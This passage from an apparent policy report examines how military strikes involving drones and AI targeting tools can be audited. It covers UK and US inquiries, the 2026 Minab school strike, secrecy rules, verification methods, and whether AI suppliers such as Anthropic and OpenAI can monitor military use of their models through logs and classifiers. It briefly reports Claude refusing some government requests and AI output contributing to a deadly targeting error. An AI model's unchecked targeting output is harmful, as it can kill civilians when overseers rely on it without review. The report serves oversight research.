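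Regular review has two advantages over an inquiry after a disaster. Committee staff saw ordinary strikes as well as notorious ones, so they could notice habits, and officials knew in advance that someone would be watching. The public can't judge how much the reviews achieved, because the committee did not publish what staff concluded about individual strikes.

Feinstein did make one general conclusion public, saying that the government's figures, which the committee had done its utmost to verify, typically put civilian deaths in single digits each year. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a London organisation that relied largely on press reports, had counted dozens in some of those years. Different definitions of a civilian may explain part of the difference. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the administration in effect counted all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants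 unless intelligence later proved otherwise. Staff who watch video of a strike can't tell from it whether the men killed were combatants.

Video can also fail to show people who are there. In January 2015 an American drone strike near the Afghan–Pakistani border killed two hostages held by al-Qaeda, Warren Weinstein and Giovanni Lo Porto. President Obama said hundreds of hours of surveillance had given no sign that civilians were present, so a committee reviewing the same footage would have had no reason to object.

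Access of this kind can depend on the goodwill of the agency under review. In June 2026 senators used a draft defence authorisation bill to demand full, unedited recordings of another campaign, the American strikes on alleged drug boats, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senators Seek to Pressure Hegseth on Iran Girls' School Strike* (2026).

### The British committee and the papers it was refused

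On 21 August 2015 a Royal Air Force drone killed Reyaad Khan, a British member of Islamic State, and two other men in a vehicle near Raqqa, Syria. It was the first time Britain had used a drone to kill a terrorist suspect outside a military campaign it was part of. The fullest public account of how legislators examined the strike is *UK Lethal Drone Strikes in Syria* (2017), by Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee. The committee's nine members, drawn from both Houses, routinely see highly classified material.

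David Cameron, the prime minister who had announced the strike, set the terms of the inquiry. The committee could examine the threat that Khan posed, using an oral briefing and assessments written at the time. It received two assessments by the domestic intelligence agency MI5 and 25 of the original intelligence reports behind them. That evidence left the members in no doubt that Khan posed a very serious threat.

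The committee had the original, dated documents, so it could notice a change that a briefing could easily have left out. In March 2015 the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre, a government body that assesses terrorist threats, had said that killing both Khan and his associate Junaid Hussain would significantly disrupt their plots, but killing only one would not. The July assessment considered a strike on Khan alone and no longer linked significant disruption to killing both men. The committee found no explanation for the change. An American strike killed Hussain three days after Khan's death.

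The papers that went to ministers might have contained an explanation, but the government refused to hand them over. The most important was a submission to the Foreign Secretary dated 1 April 2015. Officials said it contained nothing more about the threat and so fell outside the inquiry's scope. The committee also asked for material on targeting procedures and possible harm to bystanders, which the government refused for the same reason.

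Because of the refusals, the committee could not say how ministers had decided that the threat amounted to an "armed attack", the condition for their claim of self-defence. It called the government's conduct "profoundly disappointing" and wrote that "oversight and scrutiny depend on primary evidence". Officials had assured the committee that the submission contained the same information as the March assessment. The members could not confirm this without seeing the document, so they declined to give Parliament any assurance about the authorisation.

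Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights examined the government's policy and legal case but could not see the intelligence. The intelligence committee saw that material but not the advice to ministers. Neither could trace the full sequence from the first report about Khan to the order to attack, which is what an audit of human oversight most needs.

An early election weakened the published version further. The committee finished its report in December 2016 and received the last redaction requests on 12 April 2017. Six days later Theresa May, the new prime minister, announced the election. The committee normally challenges redactions over several weeks, but it accepted all of these requests so that it could publish before Parliament dissolved. In the section on harm to others, asterisks replace all of the conclusion except the statement that such harm "must always be properly assessed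 beforehand".

The committee asked the prime minister to report to Parliament on whether the strike had achieved its aims. It had no power to make the government produce the missing papers for this inquiry, because the strike lay outside its normal remit and the prime minister had set the conditions for examining it.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in the southern town of Minab. Published death tolls range from 156 (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*) to 182 (Iranian state media). Most of the dead were children. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the school and its grounds. The case therefore concerns how the target was selected, not how a drone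 crew acted, but it is relevant to drones because one sent to the same coordinates would have hit the same school.

The basic facts emerged quickly. By 11 March, American investigators had reached a preliminary finding that their own forces were responsible, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military almost immediately had evidence that the site of the school had been struck.

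Press accounts agree that old intelligence was a main cause of the Minab school strike. The Defense Intelligence Agency's data placed the school inside a military base. One analyst had questioned this as early as 2019, yet the military kept revalidating the school as a target, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) that draws on public reporting. Three sources told CNN that the platform used to develop targets also contained repeated warnings to recheck the intelligence, and that people ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

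If these accounts are right, the target file would have passed a simple audit, because reviewers had revalidated the target repeatedly and presumably recorded a date and an approval each time. To find the problem, an auditor would have had to ask what the reviewers looked at and whether anyone answered the analyst.

There is less evidence about AI's role. American forces used the Maven Smart System, a command and intelligence platform built by Palantir, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. A Bloomberg investigation in September cited officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. According to Erfan, whose newsletter is openly partisan, the investigation found that over-reliance on AI contributed to the strike, along with outdated satellite images and staff cuts. Investigators had been looking at that possibility since March, according to The New York Times'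 *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*. The article adds that Anthropic's language model Claude, which worked with Maven, helped to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets.

Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September 2026 in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. This is compatible with what the officials say. If Maven correctly passed on a record that wrongly described the school as part of a base, the software worked as designed, but the people who didn't check its output still relied on it too much. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI which merely copies existing military tasks can speed up errors caused by unchallenged assumptions.

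The kind of log that target-recommendation software should keep could settle much of this by showing what Maven displayed about the school, whether the warnings reached the person who approved the target, and how long that person spent on it. The suppliers may not be able to answer these questions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026).

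Investigators submitted independent findings to Central Command in April, according to a CNN story carried by KEYT. An official said that the command then needed to look further because the failures went back years. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relays an October Bloomberg report that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff to keep the Pentagon's report closed until after the midterm elections on 3 November, although it had been all but finished for months. The need to look further is a reasonable ground for some delay, but it does not explain that instruction. On 26 November, more than three weeks after the vote, O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had still not released its findings.

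Congress has obtained little more information than the public. In a letter dated 13 July, lawmakers demanded the complete, unredacted investigation (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). The Senate's draft defence authorisation bill would withhold three-quarters of Hegseth's travel budget until he hands over this and other overdue material.

The capacity to investigate has also shrunk. Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm has gone from ten people to one, an official told The Intercept (2026). In May the head of the command, Admiral Brad Cooper, told senators that it had one active civilian casualty investigation after using 13,629 munitions.

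### What limited each inquiry

| Case | Weapon | What investigators or readers lacked | Consequence | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kabul | Drone | The public lacked the full report | No punishment | Will to act |
| Hawija | Bombs from F-16s | The commission lacked the next morning's video until after it had reported | Compensation scheme, new inquiries, addendum | Access, because the ministry failed to find a file it had kept |
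| Senate staff reviews | Drones | Staff lacked certain knowledge of who had died, and the public lacked their conclusions | None made public | Public access |
| Reyaad Khan | Drone | The committee lacked the advice to ministers and the targeting papers | A request for a report to Parliament | Access |
| Minab | Cruise missiles | Congress and the public lack the findings | None announced by 26 November 2026 | Will to publish |

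The usual obstacle in these cases was that somebody had the evidence but did not hand it over, or had the findings but did not act on them. Missing or deleted recordings were not the main obstacle in any of them. This counts against making better recorders the first priority, at least for forces that already run large aircraft from well-equipped headquarters.

The sample is small and biased, though. A strike that leaves no usable record is less likely to lead to an inquiry, so cases in which recording failed may be missing from the table. None of these inquiries concerned a small attack drone that destroys its own memory. Recording may well be the main problem for Ukraine's crews and their opponents.

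The inquiries also don't show how often forces break their rules. Hawija was one attack in a campaign in which Dutch F-16s used weapons more than 2,100 times. If Central Command had chosen the subject of its one open investigation at random from its 13,629 munitions, it would have had about a 1% chance of finding a fault that affected 1% of them. A 95% chance of finding it would have required 299 random checks. That is a small fraction of the total, but a civilian harm team that has since shrunk to one person would have had to do them.

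In every inquiry, the organisation under examination controlled a decisive part of the process. The chain of command decided on discipline after Kabul. The Dutch ministry searched its own archives, the British prime minister set the scope of an inquiry into a strike by his own government, and Hegseth's department controls the release of the Minab report. Sorgdrager's commission had the most independence at the end of its work. When the video appeared, it could reopen its inquiry and correct its conclusions without a request from the ministry.

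## How can secret evidence be audited?

The Pentagon classified its full report on the Kabul strike to protect sources and methods, and British ministers withheld papers on the Reyaad Khan strike from a committee that routinely reads secret material. An auditor must be able to judge whether such secrecy is justified, and to check the evidence even when it is.

### What armed forces keep secret, and why

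Drone video reveals how much detail the camera can pick out, from what distance and in what light. An enemy who knows this can work out when a truck is safe from view. Flight logs reveal tactics, such as where drones wait and which way they fly home. Rules of engagement are sensitive because an enemy can exploit them, for example by parking a rocket launcher beside a hospital if drones never attack within 200 metres of one.

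The intelligence behind a target may reveal the informant who supplied it. Test reports list the software's weaknesses, such as failing to detect vehicles under a certain kind of netting. During an operation, the enemy could use a drone's position to shoot it down.

The same records can also embarrass the people who made them. Executive Order 13526, which set the American classification rules in 2009, forbids officials to classify information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment. The ban is hard to enforce because it depends on the official's motive, and one document often contains both a real secret and evidence of a mistake.

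In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the leading American case on state secrets, the Supreme Court let the government withhold an accident report that the Court had not read. A B-29 bomber had crashed in Georgia in 1948 while testing secret electronic equipment, and the widows of three civilian engineers had sued. In 2000 the daughter of one of the engineers found the declassified report. It described poor maintenance and contained little about the secret equipment. A federal appeals court still declined to reopen the case in 2005, partly because the government's secrecy claim could reasonably have covered the workings of the bomber itself.

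An auditor can make more progress by asking what harm releasing a particular item would cause. If an image would reveal a camera's resolution, that is a reason to blur the image, but not to withhold the time of the order to attack. Protecting an informant is a reason to remove a name, but not to hide the fact that the approving officer never opened the informant's report. A reason for secrecy is most suspicious when it covers a whole file, never expires and can't be checked independently, though it may still be genuine.

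### How governments refuse

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked the CIA for records about drone killings under the Freedom of Information Act, which exempts classified information and information that other laws protect. The CIA refused to say whether it had any records. It argued that confirming that it had records would reveal its involvement or interest in drone strikes, according to the appeal ruling on FindLaw. A court normally accepts such a reason if it is "logical" or "plausible". In March 2013, the appeals court rejected this one because senior officials had already spoken publicly about the strikes, according to the summary in the U.S. Department of Justice's *ACLU v. CIA* (2013). The CIA then had to describe the records it held.

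At the next stage, the CIA identified 12 legal memoranda and thousands of other records, but in 2016 the appeals court ruled against the ACLU and let the agency keep the disputed material secret, according to the ABA Journal. The court relied on the CIA's sworn statements that the records were properly classified, and held that the lower court did not need to read the records itself.

People with a security clearance may see a secret document only if they also need it for their work, a condition known as "need to know". British ministers used a similar argument when they told the committee's cleared members that the Khan papers fell outside their inquiry.

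In court, the American government can also invoke the state secrets privilege, which keeps evidence out of a case and can end it altogether. Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist who said he had survived five aerial attacks in Syria, sued because he believed the government had put him on a "kill list", and a judge allowed part of the case to proceed. After he requested evidence, the acting defence secretary and the director of national intelligence asserted the privilege, partly in statements that only the judge could read, according to Midpage's *Zaidan v. Trump* (2019). In *Zaidan et al v. Trump et al* (2019), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed the case, though the judge asked what right could be more essential than due process before a government takes a life. Klehm (2021), in *D.C. Circuit Dismisses "Kill List" Case for Lack of Standing*, reports that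 an appeals court later dismissed the case on a different ground, finding that Kareem lacked legal standing to sue.

Most of these rules keep secrets from the public and from opponents in court. They don't prevent a government from showing the same records to its own inspectors, although a narrow reading of "need to know" can block their access.

### Why openness can make a state less secure

Secrecy is a harder problem between states, because the inspector may work for a future enemy. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. In their model, one state may secretly arm and another monitors it. The first state has no reason to cheat if

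δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλG

The right side is the temptation to cheat. A round of secret arming costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If it succeeds, the state gets *G* more than it would if caught and punished. The left side is the expected loss from cheating. The state loses *S*, the benefit of the agreement, if its new weapons become known or if the monitor detects the attempt, which happens with probability τ. The factor δ, slightly below 1, discounts the future.

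Suppose *S* is 20, *G* is 60, *k* is 1 and, for simplicity, δ is 1. If each round of secret arming has a 10% chance of success, a 17% chance of detection is enough to deter it. If the chance of success is 30%, the chance of detection must be at least 79%. A hidden autonomous mode is closer to the second case, since a crew may need only an evening to load new software.

Inspections raise the chance of detecting cheating, but they can also reveal the inspected state's weaknesses to its rival. Beyond a certain level of openness, the rival would gain more by exploiting what it learned than by keeping the agreement. An agreement is therefore possible only if some level of openness is both high enough to deter cheating and low enough to be safe. If openness did not reduce security, the two states in this model could always reach a deal by making monitoring good enough.

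Coe and Vaynman support the theory with three sets of negotiations. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France rejected arms limits without them. States did limit large warships, which spies could count without inspections. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. A state's refusal to open its files is therefore weak evidence of a breach.

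The conflict between openness and security is worst when a weapon is small, quick to deploy and hard to tell from permitted ones, and when other secrets are "colocated" with it. A drone with a hidden autonomous mode meets all of these conditions. Its console holds the evidence of human control alongside the sensor video, the rules of engagement and the intelligence about the target. But rules about attacks have one advantage over limits on weapons, which is that an inspector can check an attack after it is over. This usually reveals less than a visit to a working base.

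### Which drone records are most sensitive?

The table gives a rough ranking, from most to least sensitive.

| Record | What an enemy could learn | When the danger passes | What an auditor could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live position and video | Where the drone is and what it is watching | Soon after the flight | Little that a stored copy would not show |
| Intelligence behind the target | Who or what supplied it | Perhaps never, if it came from a person | Whether the officer had good grounds |
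| Recognition software and test reports | How to fool the software | When neither it nor its successors share the weakness | How reliable its recommendations were |
| Rules of engagement | Where and when drones hold back | When commanders change the rules | Which limits applied |
| Video from the operator's screen | How well the camera sees | When the camera leaves service | What the operator could have noticed |
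| Radio link log | Which signals to jam | When the radio or its settings change | Whether a stop command could have worked |
| Times of proposals, orders and releases | How fast the unit works | Within months | The order of events and the workload |
| Approvals and training files without names | Very little | Almost at once | Whether a qualified person signed |

The records that reveal most about human judgement are mostly in the upper half of the table. Outsiders who received only the records in the last two rows would learn whether the unit followed its procedure, but not whether it attacked the right person. They could still uncover a serious failure, because if trials had shown how long a proper check takes, an auditor could establish from the times alone that an operator was given more proposals than they could check properly.

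### Auditors with security clearance

A cleared auditor can read the records where the force keeps them and publish only the findings. Australia used this approach to investigate its special forces in Afghanistan. Paul Brereton, a judge and army reserve general, led the inquiry for the military's inspector-general and could compel soldiers to testify. In 2020 he reported credible information that special forces soldiers had unlawfully killed 39 people. He found that some soldiers had placed weapons or radios on bodies to make the dead look like combatants. The mission paperwork would have misled an auditor who read it without questioning anyone. The public version of his report left out names and other sensitive details.

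The most thorough way to check human oversight is to use an auditor with a security clearance, who can compare the operator's screen with the intelligence, read the rules of engagement and interview the operator. The main weakness is that everyone else has to trust the auditor's findings, which a rival government won't do. The government may also decide that a subject is too secret even for people with clearances. Techdirt (2019) complained that the government took this position on whether Kareem was on a kill list, instead of sharing the information with cleared lawyers.

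The auditor needs a legal right to choose which attacks to examine and to open any file about them, without the unit under audit deciding whether the auditor needs to see it. The law should also let the auditor publish figures. Suppose the auditor draws 299 attacks at random and reports that 291 had an approval dated before the weapon's release, five had one dated afterwards, and three had no approval on record. A parliament could act on these figures, and publishing them would reveal almost nothing to an enemy about how the drones fight.

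### Waiting until the data lose their military value

Altmann rejects live monitoring of attacks because it would be too intrusive, could impede operations and might give enemies useful information. Under his verification scheme, states would instead hand over records months later. New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026, used a similar delay. Each year the two sides exchanged recordings of flight data from up to five of the previous year's missile launches, and the side that had made the launches chose which ones to share. An auditor of drone attacks couldn't let a unit choose, because it would pick the attacks that made it look best.

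Delaying disclosure protects positions and routes well because units move. It does little to protect the details of a camera that an air force will keep for ten years, or the rules of engagement in a war that lasts five. A unit can also continue a bad practice for another year before anyone outside notices.

The delay also weakens the evidence, because an operator can explain an approval much better the next day than a year later. A cleared investigator could interview the operator immediately and seal the recording with the engagement record. After the delay, outsiders could examine what the operator saw and how the operator explained the decision at the time.

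### Disclosing only hashes

A force can give an outside body the hash of each engagement record and keep the record itself. The American company Surety has done something similar with commercial documents since the 1990s. Customers send Surety hashes of their files, and the company combines them into a single code that it publishes each week in *The New York Times*. To backdate a document, a forger would have to change printed newspapers in libraries around the world.

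Hashes hide the contents of long files such as videos well, but they can reveal the contents of short ones. Suppose a force hashes a field that contains only the time of an order, to the second. A day has 86,400 possible times, so a laptop can hash all of them in less than a second and see which one matches. The force can prevent this by adding a long random number to the field before hashing it, and revealing that number only if it later opens the field to inspectors.

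If someone later produces a record, a hash deposited earlier shows that the record existed by the date of deposit and has not been altered since. An auditor still has to read the record to learn anything about human oversight, so hashes work best alongside cleared auditors or delayed disclosure. They are the easiest method for a government to accept, because it could start depositing hashes before agreeing who may see the records.

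### Managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets one member demand an inspection of a suspicious site in another. Its "managed access" rules let the inspected state protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. It may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also limit chemical tests to showing whether a listed substance is present, and have inspectors pick some buildings at random instead of entering them all. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it withheld has nothing to do with the suspected breach.

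To audit a drone attack, inspectors could pick one sealed record and watch the operator's recording in a state-controlled room. The state could lower the picture's resolution, crop it to the area around the target and mute the radio. It might let one inspector see a few frames in full quality. Mittelsteadt proposes a similar method for software, in which inspectors read only the parts of the code relevant to the rule.

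In this way, inspectors could establish that someone was at the console, that the order came before the attack, and that the weapon hit what the operator had selected. They would find it harder to judge whether the operator should have held back, because a picture blurred enough to hide the camera's quality might also hide a child. The convention is also a weaker precedent than its text suggests, because no member demanded an inspection of this kind in its first 25 years.

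Arms control can tolerate some of these gaps. Mittelsteadt cites Paul Nitze, a former American deputy defence secretary, who held that verification should reveal any militarily significant violation in time for the other side to respond. A single drone attack without human control would seldom be militarily significant, but it may kill someone and would still break a rule that covers every attack. Managed access could therefore meet Nitze's standard and still fail as a check on individual attacks.

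### Checks that answer only yes or no

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem, because measuring a warhead can reveal its design. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on instruments that would measure plutonium inside a closed container. A shielded computer would compare the result with a threshold and show the inspector only a green or red light. The owner has to trust that the instrument won't leak data, and the inspector has to trust that the owner hasn't rigged it to show green.

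*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, describes a way to verify warheads without recording secret information. It illustrates the idea with marbles. Alice has two cups with the same number of marbles, up to 100, and wants to prove to Bob that the numbers match without revealing them. She prepares two buckets, each holding 100 marbles minus the secret number. Bob decides which cup goes into which bucket, then counts the marbles in both. If Alice is honest, each bucket holds 100, so Bob doesn't learn the secret number. If the cups differ, she has to guess which bucket Bob will choose for each. Her chance of escaping detection is one in two, or one in 1,024 over ten rounds with fresh choices.

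For a warhead, the test uses neutron counts instead of marbles. The owner preloads the detectors with the complement of the pattern that a genuine warhead would produce, so a genuine one gives a uniform reading. In 2016, researchers showed that the method could distinguish arrangements of metal cubes, but they did not use a real warhead.

Cryptographers can give similar proofs about data. The cryptocurrency Zcash has used them since 2016 to show that hidden payments add up. A drone force could in principle prove that a sealed record contains an order signed before the release, a position inside the permitted area and the hash of an approved version of the software, without revealing any of them.

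Even yes-or-no answers leak information if inspectors can ask enough questions. Suppose they may ask whether a drone was west of any line they choose. Ten answers would narrow its position from a strip 1,024 km wide to one 1 km wide. The two sides would therefore have to agree on the questions beforehand and limit their number.

Proofs of this kind suit rules about times, places and versions. They can't show that the underlying data is true. They also can't show whether a person judged the target, because nobody can write that question as a calculation. A failed check is hard to act on, since the inspector learns only that an attack broke the rule, and somebody would still have to open the record to find out how or why.

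### Can suppliers act as monitors?

A company that sells AI to an armed force understands the software and can refuse to supply it. But a 2026 dispute in the United States showed that such a company may know little about how the armed force uses it.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, barred the American military from using them for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) calls these limits purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't see the military's prompts, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model once it was in use. The military version recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic had no access to the scores.

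In February, one source claimed that Anthropic could see how the military used Claude and was confident that the policy was being followed, while another source doubted this, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). By April, Anthropic was telling an appeals court that it had no visibility and no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). The court record supports the second source. Anthropic had a legal incentive to stress its lack of control, because the Pentagon was calling it a potential saboteur, but the judge found its evidence unrebutted.

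The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote that Anthropic had claimed "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later said that at a meeting in December 2025 the company's leaders had told the department it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. The judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond its usage policy. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. Officials also told Axios that it was unworkable to argue with a supplier about individual uses, before or after they happened.

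The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company challenged this in two courts. In August a California judge ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for its criticism. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view of the risk. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, 2026) reports that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and that the case was still open in mid-November.

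The majority also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A supplier can therefore limit some uses through training, without monitoring users. But an auditor cannot check a refusal that only the user sees.

OpenAI claimed much stronger means of checking in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). Its models would run only on cloud servers, with safety software that the company controls. OpenAI said this would let it "independently verify" that the military kept to the company's limits, using classifiers, which are programs that sort requests and answers by type. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances would also be involved. OpenAI could end the contract if the government broke it.

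A classifier could flag a request to choose targets, which is more than Anthropic could see, but it could not show whether an officer studied the answer or approved it after eight seconds. OpenAI also argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device, which its contract does not cover. This is a good argument for drones that lose their radio link, but a weaker one for drones with a working link. It also doesn't address a target list that a model writes in the cloud and a crew loads before take-off.

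The contract's wording is also narrow. It bars the system from directing autonomous weapons by itself only where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". The department's directive requires appropriate human judgement, not a person's order for each attack, so this clause may forbid little that the department allows. OpenAI says the contract ties use of its system to today's rules even if the department later loosens them. Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* reports that staff could not point to a clause supporting their claims about another limit, on bulk data collection. The article describes OpenAI's control of the safety software as a stronger argument than the contract.

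In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab school strike. "We don't know exactly how these models were used," he said, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). He also said he thought the company's principle, that a human makes the final decision, "was obeyed here". The Next Web objects that he couldn't know this without knowing how the military had used the model. Amodei may have been relying on what he knew of the military's general practice, but he would then be assuming that this strike followed it. Even if he was right, an officer who approved the target without reviewing it would satisfy the principle.

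The Pentagon's objection is convincing against a supplier that must approve uses during an operation, because a crew can't wait for a company's approval and voters did not choose the company's executives. It is less convincing against checks made afterwards, which cannot delay an attack. A supplier also makes a poor auditor because the force under audit is its customer and can replace it. Several competitors were available, and by February one of them, xAI, had accepted "all lawful use" at any level of classification, according to Axios' source.

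Suppliers could instead build the logs and let government auditors with security clearances read them. The law would need to specify who keeps the logs, because the company that trains a model may not operate the computers that run it. The Miami Herald reported that by May 2026 the Pentagon had agreements with both the companies that make models and the cloud companies that host them. An inspector general could start by comparing the risk scores in the military version of Claude with the approvals for each strike. This would not give Anthropic the military's secrets or a say in its operations.

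## What follows when an audit finds a breach?

Suppose a cleared inspector finds three drone attacks with no approval on record. All three hit enemy vehicles. The unit broke its rule, but no civilian was harmed and the press probably won't cover it. Whether anything happens next depends on who receives the finding and what power they have to act on it.

| Who can act | What they can do | What they need, if nobody died unlawfully | Main weakness |
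|---|---|---|---|
| Commander | Reprimand, retrain or remove people | Loss of confidence in someone is enough | May have tolerated the breach |
| Military court | Imprison or dismiss a soldier | A binding order that the soldier broke | Needs a culpable individual |
| Inspector general | Publish a finding and recommend changes | A subject within their remit | Cannot punish anyone |
| Testing office | Report a fault or reject a test plan | A weapon on the office's list | Cannot cancel the weapon |
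| Legislature | Withhold money or change the law | A majority | Party loyalty |
| Exporting state | Stop deliveries and spare parts | A condition in the sale | The buyer can go elsewhere |
| Treaty body | Declare a breach or suspend a member's rights | A treaty that contains the rule | Cannot compel a state |

### Punishing a breach that harmed nobody

Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the American armed forces, makes it an offence to violate a lawful general order or neglect a duty. A prosecutor doesn't have to prove that anyone came to harm. But a regulation that only gives general guidance may not support a charge, so a failure to exercise "appropriate" judgement would be hard to prosecute. An order that forbids releasing a weapon before a named officer's approval is in the log would be a much better basis for a charge. For a war crime, the prosecutor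 would need evidence of an unlawful attack, which a missing approval does not provide.

Armed forces sometimes punish harmless breaches severely. In August 2007 an American B-52 crew unknowingly flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana because airmen had skipped required checks. Nobody noticed for about 36 hours. The mistake harmed no one, but the Air Force removed several commanders. The next year, after a second lapse, involving missile parts, came to light, Defense Secretary Robert Gates forced out the service's civilian and military heads.

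The Pentagon punished no one for the Kabul strike, which its inquiry blamed on many small errors. In the B-52 case, specific people had skipped specific checks, and the presence of nuclear weapons made the breach impossible to ignore. A missing approval for a quadcopter's attack would attract far less attention, so the unit's own commander, who may have encouraged the shortcut, would probably decide the consequences.

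An inspector general is outside the unit being audited but still part of the government. US law lets the defense secretary stop the Pentagon's inspector general from auditing matters that involve sensitive operational plans or intelligence, though Congress must be told. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed that inspector general and more than a dozen others without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law required. A federal judge ruled in September 2025 that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the officials who had sued.

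### Budgets, arms sales and treaty membership

A legislature can withhold money from a drone programme until the ministry fixes a fault, without proof that anyone committed a crime or was even harmed. The Senate's draft defence bill, for example, puts a hold on Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel budget. Assembling a majority to do this is difficult. The House passed its version of the bill in July 2026 by 216 votes to 212, and the Senate's version failed to reach the floor after a 50–46 vote, according to the watchdog group POGO (2026). When margins are this narrow, a few members can remove a penalty.

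Exporting states can write conditions into a sale. In 1982 the United States suspended supplies of cluster munitions to Israel for six years because of how Israel had used them in Lebanon. A drone seller could likewise require the buyer to keep engagement records, and could withhold spare parts if the buyer failed to hand over the records. This works best when no other country can supply a similar drone. After the United States declined to sell Jordan armed drones, Jordan bought Chinese ones.

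Treaty bodies have milder penalties. In 2021 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended Syria's voting rights because its air force had been found to have used chemical weapons and it had not declared those it still held. No comparable body exists for drones. The treaty that Gubrud and Altmann propose would require each state to set penalties for violations in its own law and to make soldiers report violations and refuse to take part in them. An operator would have to refuse a weapon that did not give positive control over selecting and attacking targets. A national prosecutor could then bring a case over how a crew used a drone, whether or not the attack killed the wrong person.

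### The Pentagon's test office

Testers can find a fault before a unit uses a weapon in combat. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees tests of whether weapons work in realistic conditions, and reports to the defense secretary and Congress. Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals over the M16 rifle and the Sergeant York air defence gun, according to a letter from lawmakers published by Senator Warren's office (2026). The director cannot cancel a weapon, but by long-standing law a major programme must normally complete operational testing before full production, and the director must approve the test plan. If a drone's stop command took nine seconds to arrive during a test, the director could tell Congress before an accident happened.

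The department has proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds. The budget document *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), from the Department of War (the Pentagon's new name), lists $336.1 million for fiscal 2026 and a request for $112.4 million for fiscal 2027. Congress does not have to accept the cut. It kept 2026 funding close to the previous year's $348.7 million, even though Hegseth had ordered deep staff cuts in May 2025.

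The staff cuts took effect anyway. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined them in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The report's staffing table adds up to 89 authorised civilian positions at the testing office in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 the following January. The lawmakers' letter gives a higher starting figure, 126. The number of programmes the testing office oversaw also fell, for several reasons, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025. Even with fewer programmes, it went from about three per position to almost four, on GAO's numbers.

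The remaining staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, some in fields they did not know. A halt to a support contract disrupted their access to test data for about two months, and they had less secure office space for classified work. They also worried that the armed services could avoid some tests by using a faster route for buying weapons. In February 2026 the office's list included only 15 of the roughly 110 programmes on that route, according to Senator Warren's office. A service that wants a cheap drone within months may well use the faster route.

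Hegseth's order said the office performed "redundant, nonessential, non-statutory functions", as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*. He thought it slowed the delivery of the best weapons to soldiers. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), he estimated that the changes would save $300 million a year, which is most of what the office had been spending. Slow testing can leave soldiers without a useful weapon while they wait for the results, and GAO found that the changes streamlined some processes. But the lawmakers wrote that as of May 2026 the department had given them no analysis to justify the cuts.

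The loss matters most for human oversight requirements that an auditor can check only with test results, such as a limit on how many drones one operator may supervise.

### One commander as user, buyer and tester

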